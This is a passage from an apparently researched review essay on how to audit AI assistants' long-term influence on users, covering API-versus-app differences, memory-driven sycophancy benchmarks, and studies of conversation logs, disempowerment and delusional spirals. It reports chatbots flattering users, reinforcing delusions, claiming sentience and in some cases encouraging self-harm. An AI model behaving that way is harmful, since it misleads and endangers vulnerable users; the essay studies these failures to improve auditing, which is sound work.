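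Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, tested directly whether simulated people change their beliefs as real people do. In an earlier experiment, people had rated how far they agreed with a political statement, seen other participants' ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. The researchers gave 12 models the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these people and showed each simulated counterpart what the real person had seen. The counterparts' first ratings matched the real ones poorly, with a correlation of at most 0.31, and the counterparts changed their ratings more than people did. In 11 of the 12 models, the changes followed other people's opinions more closely than the human changes did, and in 8 of those the difference was statistically significant.

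If simulated users also yield too easily to an assistant, audits that rely on their opinions will exaggerate its influence. The study used open models and brief personas, however, so more detailed personas might work better. Proma and colleagues cite research in which models given long interviews with 1,000 people reproduced their answers almost as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But reproducing a person's present answers is easier than predicting how a conversation would change those answers.

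To validate a simulation of long-run influence, researchers could randomly assign several hundred people to an assistant with or without memory and follow them for months. They would use each person's first survey to build a simulated counterpart, run it in both arms, and publish the predicted effects before the human results came in. They should then compare the predicted and actual differences between the arms, both overall and among heavy users and lonely users. The test should also include changes to the assistant that turn out to have no effect on people, because otherwise a simulation that always predicts an effect would appear to succeed. A good result would apply only to similar outcomes and periods. For example, a simulation that correctly predicted opinions about a power station after three months could still be wrong about loneliness after a year.

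## Whether tests reach the assistant that people use

Even a test with a realistic simulated user reveals little about ChatGPT if the assistant tested behaves differently from the one in the app. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through the API. Whether such results hold for the app depends on what the company adds between the model and the user.

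### What lies between a model and its reply

When the user types a question about reactor safety into an app, the company's software first chooses a model to answer it, a step called routing. The choice may depend on her subscription, on whether her account is part of an experiment, or on what she wrote. OpenAI, for example, has announced that ChatGPT may move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a model that reasons at length before replying. Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens when researchers call GPT-4o through the API.

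The software then assembles the text that the model will read, which includes the system prompt, any stored memories, the conversation so far and her question. If the model searches the web or uses other tools, the software adds the results to the text. Company settings control how random the wording is and how long the model may reason. A filter may block or alter the reply before she sees it. Researchers who call the API normally get no hidden system prompt, no memory and no tools except those they supply.

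*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* divides this process into nine layers and describes what an outsider can do about each. Auditors can switch off visible memory and most tools, and vary the system prompt and randomness in the API, but they cannot see hidden routing or confirm which version of a model produced a reply. The company can change any layer without changing the name users see.

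### The same model in the app and through the API

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether these layers matter for conversations about delusions. They took 14 opening messages from Spiral-Bench, on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and the first signs of mania. They ran each one with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both through the API and on the ChatGPT website, for 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On the website, research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand.

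Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful and four protective behaviors, using Spiral-Bench's three-point scale. The table shows the total strength of each behavior in an average reply. A total can exceed 3 because one reply may contain several instances.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
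| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o's harmful behavior was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website, so an API audit would have made the product look worse than it was. GPT-5 showed more harmful and less protective behavior on the website, but the evidence for this difference is much weaker. Its harmful totals differ by 0.31, with standard errors of 0.65 and 0.42, so chance could easily produce the gap. The gap in protective behavior is larger, but it is only about 1.8 times its standard error if the conversations are treated as independent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

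The gap for GPT-4o also depended on the length of the conversation. Through the API, the model reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes from the start. On the website it began more cautiously, but after about 15 turns the two behaved similarly. Whatever made the website safer may therefore have less effect in long conversations, which worry researchers most.

The two human graders' scores correlated only modestly (0.41), which limits what readers can conclude from individual rows. The graders agreed better on the harmful and protective totals (0.52) and on suggestions of outside help (0.68), but poorly on sycophancy (0.21) and hardly at all on harmful advice (0.09). Each agreed more closely with a GPT-5 judge than with the other human. The main comparisons came out the same way whichever grader the researchers used.

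### When the model changes under the same name

Spiral-Bench tested GPT-5 in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same endpoint (the address to which researchers send their requests) in early October and compared the results on the same 14 openings. Harmful behavior was about ten times as intense as protective behavior in August, but by October protective behavior was more intense, by a difference of the same order.

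GPT-5 graded both sets of replies, so this result lacks the human check that the other comparisons had. But the GPT-4o endpoint behaved roughly the same on both dates, and a change in the simulated user or the judge would probably have affected both endpoints. The most likely explanation is therefore a change in the GPT-5 model or its settings.

The endpoint's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, did not change. OpenAI's documentation describes it as pointing to the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT currently uses, so researchers can expect the model behind it to change, but they can't tell from the name when it does. Anyone who quoted the August result in October would have been describing an assistant that the endpoint no longer provided.

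### How large the gap is, and in which direction

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compared the API and chatbot routes on a larger scale, testing seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Between March and May 2026, the researchers asked every system each question five times by each route. They used the same network and type of subscription for each company's accounts, turned memory off, opened a fresh browser profile for each run and sent matching requests within seconds of each other. They also disabled web search or, for Gemini, instructed the model not to use it.

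Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the apps, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs of the same question were either both correct or both incorrect 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the apps.

The largest gap between API and app results was on the sycophancy test. Each item is a pair of posts about a quarrel, one written from each side, and a model is sycophantic if it tells both writers they are in the right. The systems avoided this in 79% of pairs through the API and 67% in the apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest difference, avoiding it in 72.6% of pairs through the API and 44.2% in the app. On the other eight benchmarks, the gap averaged about 2.4 points.

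The researchers then tried to make the API behave like the apps. Adding publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the apps', but the average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings did not help either. Three accounts with the same subscription performed alike on a test of social bias, so differences between accounts are an unlikely explanation. The apps may run different versions of the models, which outsiders cannot check.

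Klem and Peters focused on sycophancy and added DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant. They collected 57,000 replies to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used the paired quarrels and also posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. They checked whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account of the situation.

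Across all four measures, sycophancy was more common in the app than through the API for ChatGPT (81.6% against 63.6%), Claude (63.8% against 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% against 47.1%). It was less common in the app for DeepSeek (60.5% against 68.3%). That difference came from the paired quarrels, in which DeepSeek told both sides they were right in 43.0% of pairs in the app and 82.3% through the API. Like the other three apps, DeepSeek's app softened criticism more often than its API did.

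Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's reversal may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. But that alone doesn't explain why such norms would shape the app more than the API, since the same company makes both. They also acknowledge that validation and gentle criticism are sometimes good manners, which makes the paired quarrels the clearest of their four tests.

On that test, the two studies disagree about ChatGPT, though both used version 5.3. Klem and Peters found the app 24 points more sycophantic than the API, while the benchmark study found it 3 points less sycophantic, a difference that could be due to chance. Klem and Peters asked for a verdict without an explanation, and the benchmark study used Enterprise accounts with all tools disabled. Either choice might have affected the results, but neither study measured its effect separately. An auditor therefore cannot estimate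 the app's sycophancy by adding a standard correction to API results.

The app and the API differ more when they search the web. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* sent 117 real shopping questions to the ChatGPT and Gemini apps, then sent each question to the matching API, typically 0.17 seconds after capturing the app's answer. Of the websites displayed by either the ChatGPT app or its API, an average of 12.0% appeared in both. For Gemini, the average was 14.8%. Part of the difference is ordinary variation, since the apps often recommended different products when the researchers repeated a question.

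### Questions put through real people's accounts

These comparisons used new accounts or switched personalization off. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo instead recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each person pasted 13 fixed prompts into their own account and copied the replies into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, and four were benchmark questions about medicine or morality. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly through an API, with no user history, to the models the participants used, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

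The users' accounts gave much more varied recommendations than the API. When the prompt asked for companies, the API named Tesla in 93% of replies and Patagonia in 91%, while the users' accounts named them in 35% and 37%. On one medical question with four possible answers, the users between them received all four. The researchers had picked benchmark questions on which the API already gave inconsistent answers, so this doesn't show how often two people would receive different answers to an ordinary factual question.

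Wang and colleagues attribute the variety to personalization, but they did not try the same prompts on new accounts in the apps, so their design cannot separate personalization from the other differences between an app and an API. If new accounts had also named Tesla 35% of the time, the users' histories would explain little of the variety.

They also tried to imitate real accounts by giving the API either a stranger's past conversations or a short description of a user. The descriptions generally produced more varied replies than either the past conversations or the real accounts. An auditor who tests personalization with invented profiles could therefore overstate how much real users' replies differ.

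### What stored memory does to sycophancy

Researchers can isolate the effect of memory by giving one model the same history in different forms. Two benchmarks do this with memory systems that developers can add to a model. These systems extract short notes from a conversation and insert them into the text that the model reads later. Neither benchmark tests the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so their figures show what memory can do without measuring its effect in those products.

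Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, introduced a benchmark called MIST. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science or medicine, or a moral view that would justify a wrong act. The model then answers a related multiple-choice question, either with no history, with the whole conversation, or with only the notes from a memory system. The score is:

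sycophancy rate = questions on which the model switches from the correct answer to the user's wrong one / questions it answers correctly with no history

On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when it read the whole conversation. With notes from the memory systems Zep, MemOS and Mem0, the rate rose to 18.1%, 34.3% and 41.2%. The rate rose much less on scientific and medical questions, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

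Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to the notes, which often record what the user believes but omit the assistant's correction. Suppose a user says in January that a reactor can explode like an atomic bomb, and the assistant explains why it can't. If the note contains only her belief, the error may return in June. Consistent with this, the assistant's criticism in the original conversation hardly changed the later rate with Mem0, which was 43.7% after a supportive assistant and 42.1% after a critical one. With Zep, whose notes seem to preserve more of the assistant's side, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. In another test, replacing Mem0's notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation cut its rate from 41.0% to 12.8%.

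*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on a wider range of tasks. The table shows results for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the full history and with four of the systems. The first column of figures covers factual questions where the stored memory points to a wrong answer, the second covers cases where verified evidence contradicts the memory, and the third covers preferences the user has since changed.

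| History given to the model | Follows a misleading memory | Follows memory over evidence | Uses an outdated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 32.7% | 40.3% | 16.3% |
| A-Mem | 32.0% | 17.4% | 23.8% |
| Mem0 | 32.5% | 51.0% | 41.4% |
| LightMem | 39.0% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| SuperMemory | 40.0% | 98.0% | 25.1% |

With no history, the model gave the misleading answer to 18.7% of the factual questions. The full conversation raised this to 32.7%, and A-Mem and Mem0 did not raise it further. This complicates MIST's explanation, because it shows that a model can adopt a user's old error even when it reads the full conversation.

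When evidence contradicted the memory, rates for the same model ranged from 17.4% to 98.0% depending on the memory system. The last column matters most over a long period. A user who has changed her mind about nuclear power may keep receiving replies suited to her earlier view, which could pull her back toward it. Xiang and colleagues also told the model to use memory only when appropriate. This often helped when evidence and memory conflicted, but it made the model worse at personal recommendations, where memory is useful.

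### Designing an audit that lasts for months

Together, these results suggest that to test an assistant as a long-term user experiences it, an auditor needs accounts in the app itself, with memory on, that hold conversations over several months. She also has to check what the accounts have stored, because the assistant may not remember every conversation.

An auditor who doesn't check what an assistant has saved can mistake an account for a personalized one. For *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) opened ChatGPT accounts for personas with Democratic or Republican views. They repeated statements such as a preference for gun control up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved none of them. When they instead gave reasons and answered ChatGPT's questions, it saved a view on abortion after eight messages. It then immediately saved bare statements about two other subjects.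 On the Republican account, ChatGPT saved nothing from 11 messages about gun rights.

Each account with memory on needs a matched account with memory off that has the same subscription and receives the same messages on the same days. If a language model improvises the user's side, it may end up playing a different person in each account, as in the simulations that Lin and colleagues examined. A fixed script avoids this, but the scripted user will sometimes ignore what the assistant has just written.

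At regular intervals, the auditor puts a fixed set of probe questions to every account, such as paired quarrels and questions about reactor safety. The assistant can store these questions in memory. Kirgis and colleagues used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next, but this also prevented them from testing memory. The auditor can instead check for distortion by keeping some accounts free of probe questions until the final month. If the answers from those accounts then resemble the rest, the earlier probes probably did not distort the results.

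A single reply to each question is not enough. When Klem and Peters sent the same posts to the apps three times, all three replies received the same label in only 76% of cases on the measures that a language model judged. For a yes-or-no measure, a standard formula gives the number of replies needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a given gap at the usual 5% threshold:

replies per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / gap²

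Here p is the typical rate of the behavior. If about half of replies are sycophantic, an auditor needs 392 replies per group to detect a gap of 10 percentage points. Ten accounts per group, with 40 questions each, would supply 400. She would need more in practice, because replies from the same account or to the same question tend to be similar.

The auditor should store the original text of every reply, along with its date and time, the model name shown on the screen, the account's settings and the contents of the account's memory. One fixed version of a judge should grade all the replies at the end, because a judge that changed during the audit could create a trend in the scores even if the assistant stayed the same.

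The matched accounts make it possible to separate personalization from updates to the model. New accounts, opened at each round of questions, provide a further check. Suppose the sycophancy rates are as follows:

| Accounts | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running, memory on | 40% | 62% |
| Long-running, memory off | 40% | 52% |
| Opened for that round | 40% | 52% |

memory effect = (62 − 40) − (52 − 40) = 10 points

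The rate rose by 12 points even in accounts without memory, which suggests that the company updated the assistant. Memory added another 10 points. If long-running accounts with memory off had reached 55% while new accounts stayed at 52%, the company might have been using the older accounts' history in some way that the memory setting does not control.

The subtraction assumes that an update affects accounts with and without memory equally. That assumption fails if the company changes the memory system, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The gap between the two groups would then jump on the date of the change, and the auditor should report the effect of memory separately before and after that date.

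## What conversation logs show about change in a person

Researchers can search conversation logs for signs that people's beliefs or habits changed over weeks or years. Test accounts have no beliefs or habits to influence, though they can show how an assistant's replies change over several months. Companies hold most conversation logs, as Mitchell and colleagues note, but some users publish or donate their own. Several studies have found that emotional or potentially harmful conversations became more common over time, but this does not establish that individual users changed.

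### How researchers analyze a million conversations

No team can read a million conversations, so researchers use language models for most of the reading. Sharma and colleagues drew a random sample of about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, and no researcher read any of them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little relevance to the study, such as purely technical requests, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated these as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on seven scales and wrote short descriptions of what happened in them. Software then grouped descriptions with similar meanings, and a model summarized each group, using illustrative quotes in place of users' own words.

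To check the ratings, a person used the same seven scales to rate 50 other conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Opus 4.5's ratings matched the person's in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. In a separate test, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

This check of 50 conversations is too small to validate the rates of rare events, such as the 0.076% of conversations flagged as having a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. If the whole process flagged just one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 50 of the 76 flagged in every 100,000 would be false alarms. The check cannot rule out an error rate that low.

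Some judgments are hard for people too. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) asked whether conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot had completed the user's task. Two human raters agreed on only 62% of a test sample, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with one of them on 52% and the other on 39%. In another set of logs, many conversations that the model labeled incomplete had no task, because the user had written only something like "Hi".

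### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment partly by whether people's judgments and actions fit their own values. A log rarely shows those values, so the researchers mainly measured *potential* disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's control over access to medicines and influence on how patients understand their health, which may or may not disempower patients, depending on what the doctor does. An assistant has severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for example, it confirms her belief in a government plot. The potential for disempowerment is also severe if she systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant, or lets it make many decisions in different parts of her life.

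The potential was at least moderate in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

The researchers called disempowerment "actualized" if the conversation contained signs that it had occurred, such as a user's regret over sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found actualized distortion of beliefs in about 720 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.048%), of actions in about 270 (0.018%), and of value judgments in none. They think these rates are probably a minimum, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But false positives would inflate the rates, and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed cases for testing the classifiers that detected actualized disempowerment. Logs also seldom show whether a user held a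 belief before the conversation.

The study's main limit is that privacy restrictions confined it to single conversations, so the researchers could detect change only within each one. In the data, one person with ten severe conversations looks the same as ten people with one each. If someone receives mild flattery about the same quarrel thirty times, the data show thirty unconnected mild ratings. In most conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, typically because the user sought validation, received it and built on it. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgments or decisions mostly stayed at the same level.

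Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but the share was well below average where there were signs that users regretted their actions. This may be because people notice when they regret a message but not when a belief they hold is false. Users saw no alternative replies, so the ratings do not show that they would have preferred these replies to better ones.

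### Why a rising total need not mean that people changed

Among rated conversations from the year to late 2025, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rate climbed over several months rather than all at once. Personal topics became more common, which explains some of the rise, but the rate also increased within those topics.

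Users may have become more vulnerable or more willing to disclose their problems, or a different group may have started giving feedback. The researchers could not separate these explanations. They also point out that better models make fewer basic mistakes for users to complain about. Personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the feedback even if people had no more of them than before.

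This would be a composition effect, in which a total changes because the mix of people or conversations behind it changes. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of light users' conversations and 5% of heavy users' conversations. Heavy users account for 20% of all conversations at first. Then more heavy users join, and their share grows to 40%:

before: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

after: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

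The total has risen by almost half, although no individual user has changed. A company that published only totals could appear to be making its users worse when it had just attracted more heavy users.

Hicke and Tomlinson found a similar effect in real data. They followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users from April to September 2024, leaving out anyone who had used it in the previous three months so that most would be new. They compared them with random samples of about 1,000 conversations a day. In the daily samples, the average number of messages users sent per conversation rose by about half, but among the people they followed, moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time.

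Some of the other changes within individuals went in the same direction as the trends in the daily samples and some went in the opposite direction, but they were usually much smaller than those trends, which were about three times as large overall. Most of the difference came from new arrivals, who behaved differently from people who had joined earlier. The most active users had also differed from other users since their earliest conversations, so their habits were not mainly a result of long use.

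Hicke and Tomlinson's study is strong evidence against treating an aggregate trend as a trend in individuals, but it doesn't show that assistants leave people unchanged. It measured tasks, topics and writing style, which may be more stable than attachment or trust. They also acknowledge that averages could hide individual changes in opposite directions.

### Following the same people

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the assistant aloud. They selected people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. About 6,000 of these people held most of their conversations in English. Over three months, the researchers used automated classifiers to check conversations for 25 signs of emotional use,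 such as loneliness, requests for support or the assistant's use of pet names, and no person read the conversations.

Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. Among the top tenth of users on each measure, flagged conversations were common, and a few people had more than half of their conversations flagged.

To measure change, the researchers fitted a straight line to each person's daily results:

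share of conversations flagged on day t = a + b × t

A positive slope b means that the person's conversations triggered the classifier more often over time. If b were 0.002 per day, for example, the share of conversations that triggered it would rise by 18 percentage points over 90 days. The researchers included only people who were active on at least 14 days, roughly the more active half. Most of these users had slopes that were close to zero or negative, but a small group had positive slopes.

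A composition effect cannot explain these slopes, because each is calculated from one person's conversations over time. But the way people were selected may have made declines more likely. Someone who reaches the top 1,000 on a particular day may be having an unusually emotional week, and her later conversations would tend to be calmer whatever the assistant did. The study also analyzed only voice conversations, so someone who switched to confiding by text would seem to have stopped confiding. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model or events in users' lives caused some users' slopes to rise. They also ran a randomized trial alongside this analysis.

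*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a much longer record. Its dataset, InVivoGPT, contains about 825,000 exchanges donated by 300 people who had requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law. The histories span 714 days on average. The share of conversations showing what the researchers call steering, in which users followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions, rose from about 11% before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024 to almost 50% later.

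The study measured something milder than the word "steering" suggests. Its measure includes any case in which ChatGPT ended a reply with a follow-up question or a request for information and the user went along with it. For example, a person who asks for a running plan and tells ChatGPT her age when asked counts as having followed its lead. GPT-4o labeled the exchanges, and its labels were correct about 75% of the time in a check of 50 conversations.

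The share of conversations in which users follow a suggestion could have risen without any change in their willingness to follow suggestions. Suppose a user always accepts 40% of the assistant's suggestions. If the assistant makes one suggestion in a quarter of her conversations, she follows one in 10% of her conversations. If a new version makes one suggestion in every conversation, she follows one in 40%. A better measure of change in the user is the share of suggestions she accepts. InVivoGPT's donors accepted about 43% of suggestions across the whole period. To show that people had become more compliant, researchers would need to find that this share rose among the same donors.

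Other results also suggest that ChatGPT changed more than its users did. The share of its messages that sounded human, for example by expressing feelings, rose from about 30% to about 60%, while the share of users' messages that treated it as human stayed between 20% and 30%. The proportion of donors who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%, but people who use an assistant more often have more chances to do so. Companionship's average share of donors' exchanges grew only from 5.7% to 9.1%.

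### Separating the explanations

Karnam and colleagues report most of their trends by calendar month. To find out whether use changes people, researchers also need to sort the data by tenure (how long each person has used the assistant) and by model version. The table below uses invented data to show the share of conversations that a classifier flags for three groups of users. In this example, the company introduces a new model at the start of July.

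| Users who joined in | January | June | July, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| June | – | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| July | – | – | 1.5% |

The January group's rate rose by half a point in five months under the old model, or about 0.1 points a month. New users in June started at the same 1.0% as new users in January, so the season, the news or a gradual shift in who joins probably doesn't explain the rise. Tenure is the most likely cause. In July, both existing groups rose by 0.6 points. Tenure would account for about 0.1 of that, so the new model probably added the other 0.5. New users in July also started half a point higher than earlier newcomers, which fits this explanation.

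If the rise came only from a changing mix of users, each group's rate would stay flat and newer groups would start higher. If only the model had changed, the rates would stay flat until July and then jump together.

Even a clear effect of length of use has more than one possible cause, because the assistant may treat long-standing users differently. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the histories of 80 InVivoGPT donors and found 2,050 details that ChatGPT had saved to its memory, 96% of them without an explicit request. About half of the details contained psychological information, such as a user's fears or goals. A donor who confides more in her second year may have grown more trusting, or she may be responding to an assistant that has stored more about her. Researchers could compare long-standing users with memory on and off, but people who turn memory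 off may already have been less inclined to confide.

### Logs from people who reported delusions

Researchers can learn little from averages about the few people who come to serious harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The users or their families provided the logs, and many of them came from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. They used a Gemini model to label each message for 28 features, such as delusional thinking by the user or a claim by the chatbot to be sentient.

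In the logs, 15.5% of users' messages were labeled as delusional and 21.2% of chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. More than 70% of chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

Two researchers read every message that the model had labeled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones, so almost four in ten of the violence labels were wrong. That proportion would probably be even higher in ordinary logs, where violent thoughts are presumably much rarer.

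Conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or the participants who formed romantic attachments may have held the longest conversations anyway.

These logs record in detail what chatbots wrote to people who were losing touch with reality, which no simulation can establish. We can't tell from them which features are dangerous, because the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of similar users who stayed well. Sycophancy in 70% of messages would be stronger evidence that sycophancy is dangerous if the rate among untroubled users were 20% than if it were 65%. Moore and colleagues warn that many of the features also occur in harmless conversations.

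### What logs leave out

A log contains only what a person chose to type or say. The user who wavered about the nuclear power station may have asked many questions about reactors without stating her opinion. A question about what happens when cooling fails could come from a worried opponent or from a supporter preparing for a public meeting.

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) tested how much logs reveal about a person's state of mind by linking 187,093 conversations from 766 people to a standard questionnaire about symptoms of depression. People with at least moderate symptoms devoted 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others, and used ChatGPT more at night. These differences were too small to identify individuals. Given one random person with such symptoms and one without, the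 researchers' best model gave the person with symptoms a higher score only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the people it flagged, 34% had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants.

The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the histories went back much further, so the test may understate how much recent conversations reveal. Still, it suggests that researchers who want to know how someone feels need to ask that person rather than rely on conversation histories alone.

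Logs also omit most of life away from the screen. Sehgal and colleagues could not tell whether people turned to ChatGPT instead of friends and professionals or as well as them. The same late-night conversation might be a sign of growing isolation if it replaces talking to other people, and harmless if it doesn't. One company's logs also miss its users' conversations with other companies' chatbots. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports a survey of 354 people who used chatbots for emotional support, of whom 28.8% used more than one. If a person moves her private conversations from ChatGPT to Claude, it will seem to ChatGPT's auditors that she has become less dependent.

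Donated logs come from an even narrower group. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 eligible participants completed the study and donated their ChatGPT histories. InVivoGPT included only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who tried ChatGPT and soon gave it up.

People who quit can create a false trend even in a complete set of logs. Suppose a classifier flags 4% of the conversations from one group of 50 users and none from another group of 50. If both groups talk equally often, the overall rate is 2%. If the unflagged group loses interest and leaves, the rate doubles to 4%, although nobody's conversations have changed. Comparing only people who appear in the logs at both dates removes this error, but it leaves out everyone who stopped, whether from boredom or because the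 assistant had harmed them. A survey can still reach them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, surveyed 439 people a second time and recorded whether they still used chatbots.

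## Who can obtain the data

A survey can reach people who have stopped using an assistant, but researchers also need the conversations to learn what the assistant wrote to them. Researchers can get these conversations in six main ways.

| Route | What researchers obtain | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Study run by the company | Records of millions of users, with internal details such as model versions | Outsiders can't choose the questions or repeat the analysis |
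| Partnership between a company and a university | Some of the same records, and sometimes experiments inside the product | The company chooses its partners and what to tell them |
| Public collection of chats | Text that anyone can reanalyze | Few users return for long, and they know strangers may read their chats |
| Data donation | Long personal histories that researchers can link to surveys | Small groups of volunteers |
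| Browser tracking | Replies as they appeared on screen, and visits to other sites | Misses phone apps, and the company may object |
| Access compelled by law | Internal data that a company might not volunteer | Covers only certain services and risks |

### Records that companies control

Companies have the most complete data, but outsiders can't check what they do with it. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations on a different week of data or with a different classifier. Readers also can't tell whether a company has run other studies and not published the results.

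A partnership solves only part of this problem, as the unreported emergency changes to Facebook's feed in 2020 showed. A stronger agreement would require the company to give its partners a dated list of every change that affected participants.

OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced in November 2026 that up to 200,000 researchers would get free ChatGPT Plus subscriptions. They can use these to analyze their own data or test the assistant, but not to see how other people's conversations develop.

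WildChat, the best-known public collection, is a good source of realistic questions for testing an assistant but a poor one for studying change over a year. It comes from a chatbot that outside researchers built on OpenAI's API. It contains 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users, but Karnam and colleagues calculated that nearly 95% of these users had only one conversation. Only 837 were active enough to qualify for InVivoGPT, the collection of donated ChatGPT histories. A sample of those 837 averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, compared with 6.0 in InVivoGPT. WildChat's users also knew that their chats would be shared, so they may have avoided private subjects.

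### Watching from outside

Researchers who don't want to depend on a company for data can record what appears in volunteers' browsers, as Chen and colleagues did with YouTube. For an assistant, this would capture the replies each volunteer received, along with what they read beforehand, such as news about a power station they then asked about.

Even when users volunteer their data, a company can interfere through its terms of service. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University whose browser extension let volunteers share the political ads they saw. Facebook argued that the extension broke its rules and collected information about people who had not agreed to take part. The researchers replied that their volunteers had consented and that they were collecting ads, not private information about other users.

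Sock puppets face a similar risk, since OpenAI's terms forbid extracting ChatGPT's output automatically. Losing an account would harm a study of long-term influence more than it would most other audits, because an auditor can replace a new account in minutes but not one with ten months of stored memory. A company that wanted independent audits could promise not to close accounts that researchers had registered with it in advance, although it would then know which accounts to treat differently. Researchers could instead register the accounts with a regulator or another third party.

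### What a donated history contains

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues built a website that guided ChatGPT users through requesting their data and uploading it. The data included the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, the time of each message, the name of the model, ratings of replies, a list of conversations shared with others, and uploaded or generated files. Participants had to donate their conversations but could withhold the rest, and the researchers did not collect the file with names and contact details. The researchers paid $5 for the conversations and smaller amounts for the other files and a survey.

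About half of these donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally doesn't apply. ChatGPT's built-in export tool makes donation possible even in countries without such a law. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) used it to collect 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Each donor also reported their age and gender, details that companies' published analyses usually leave out.

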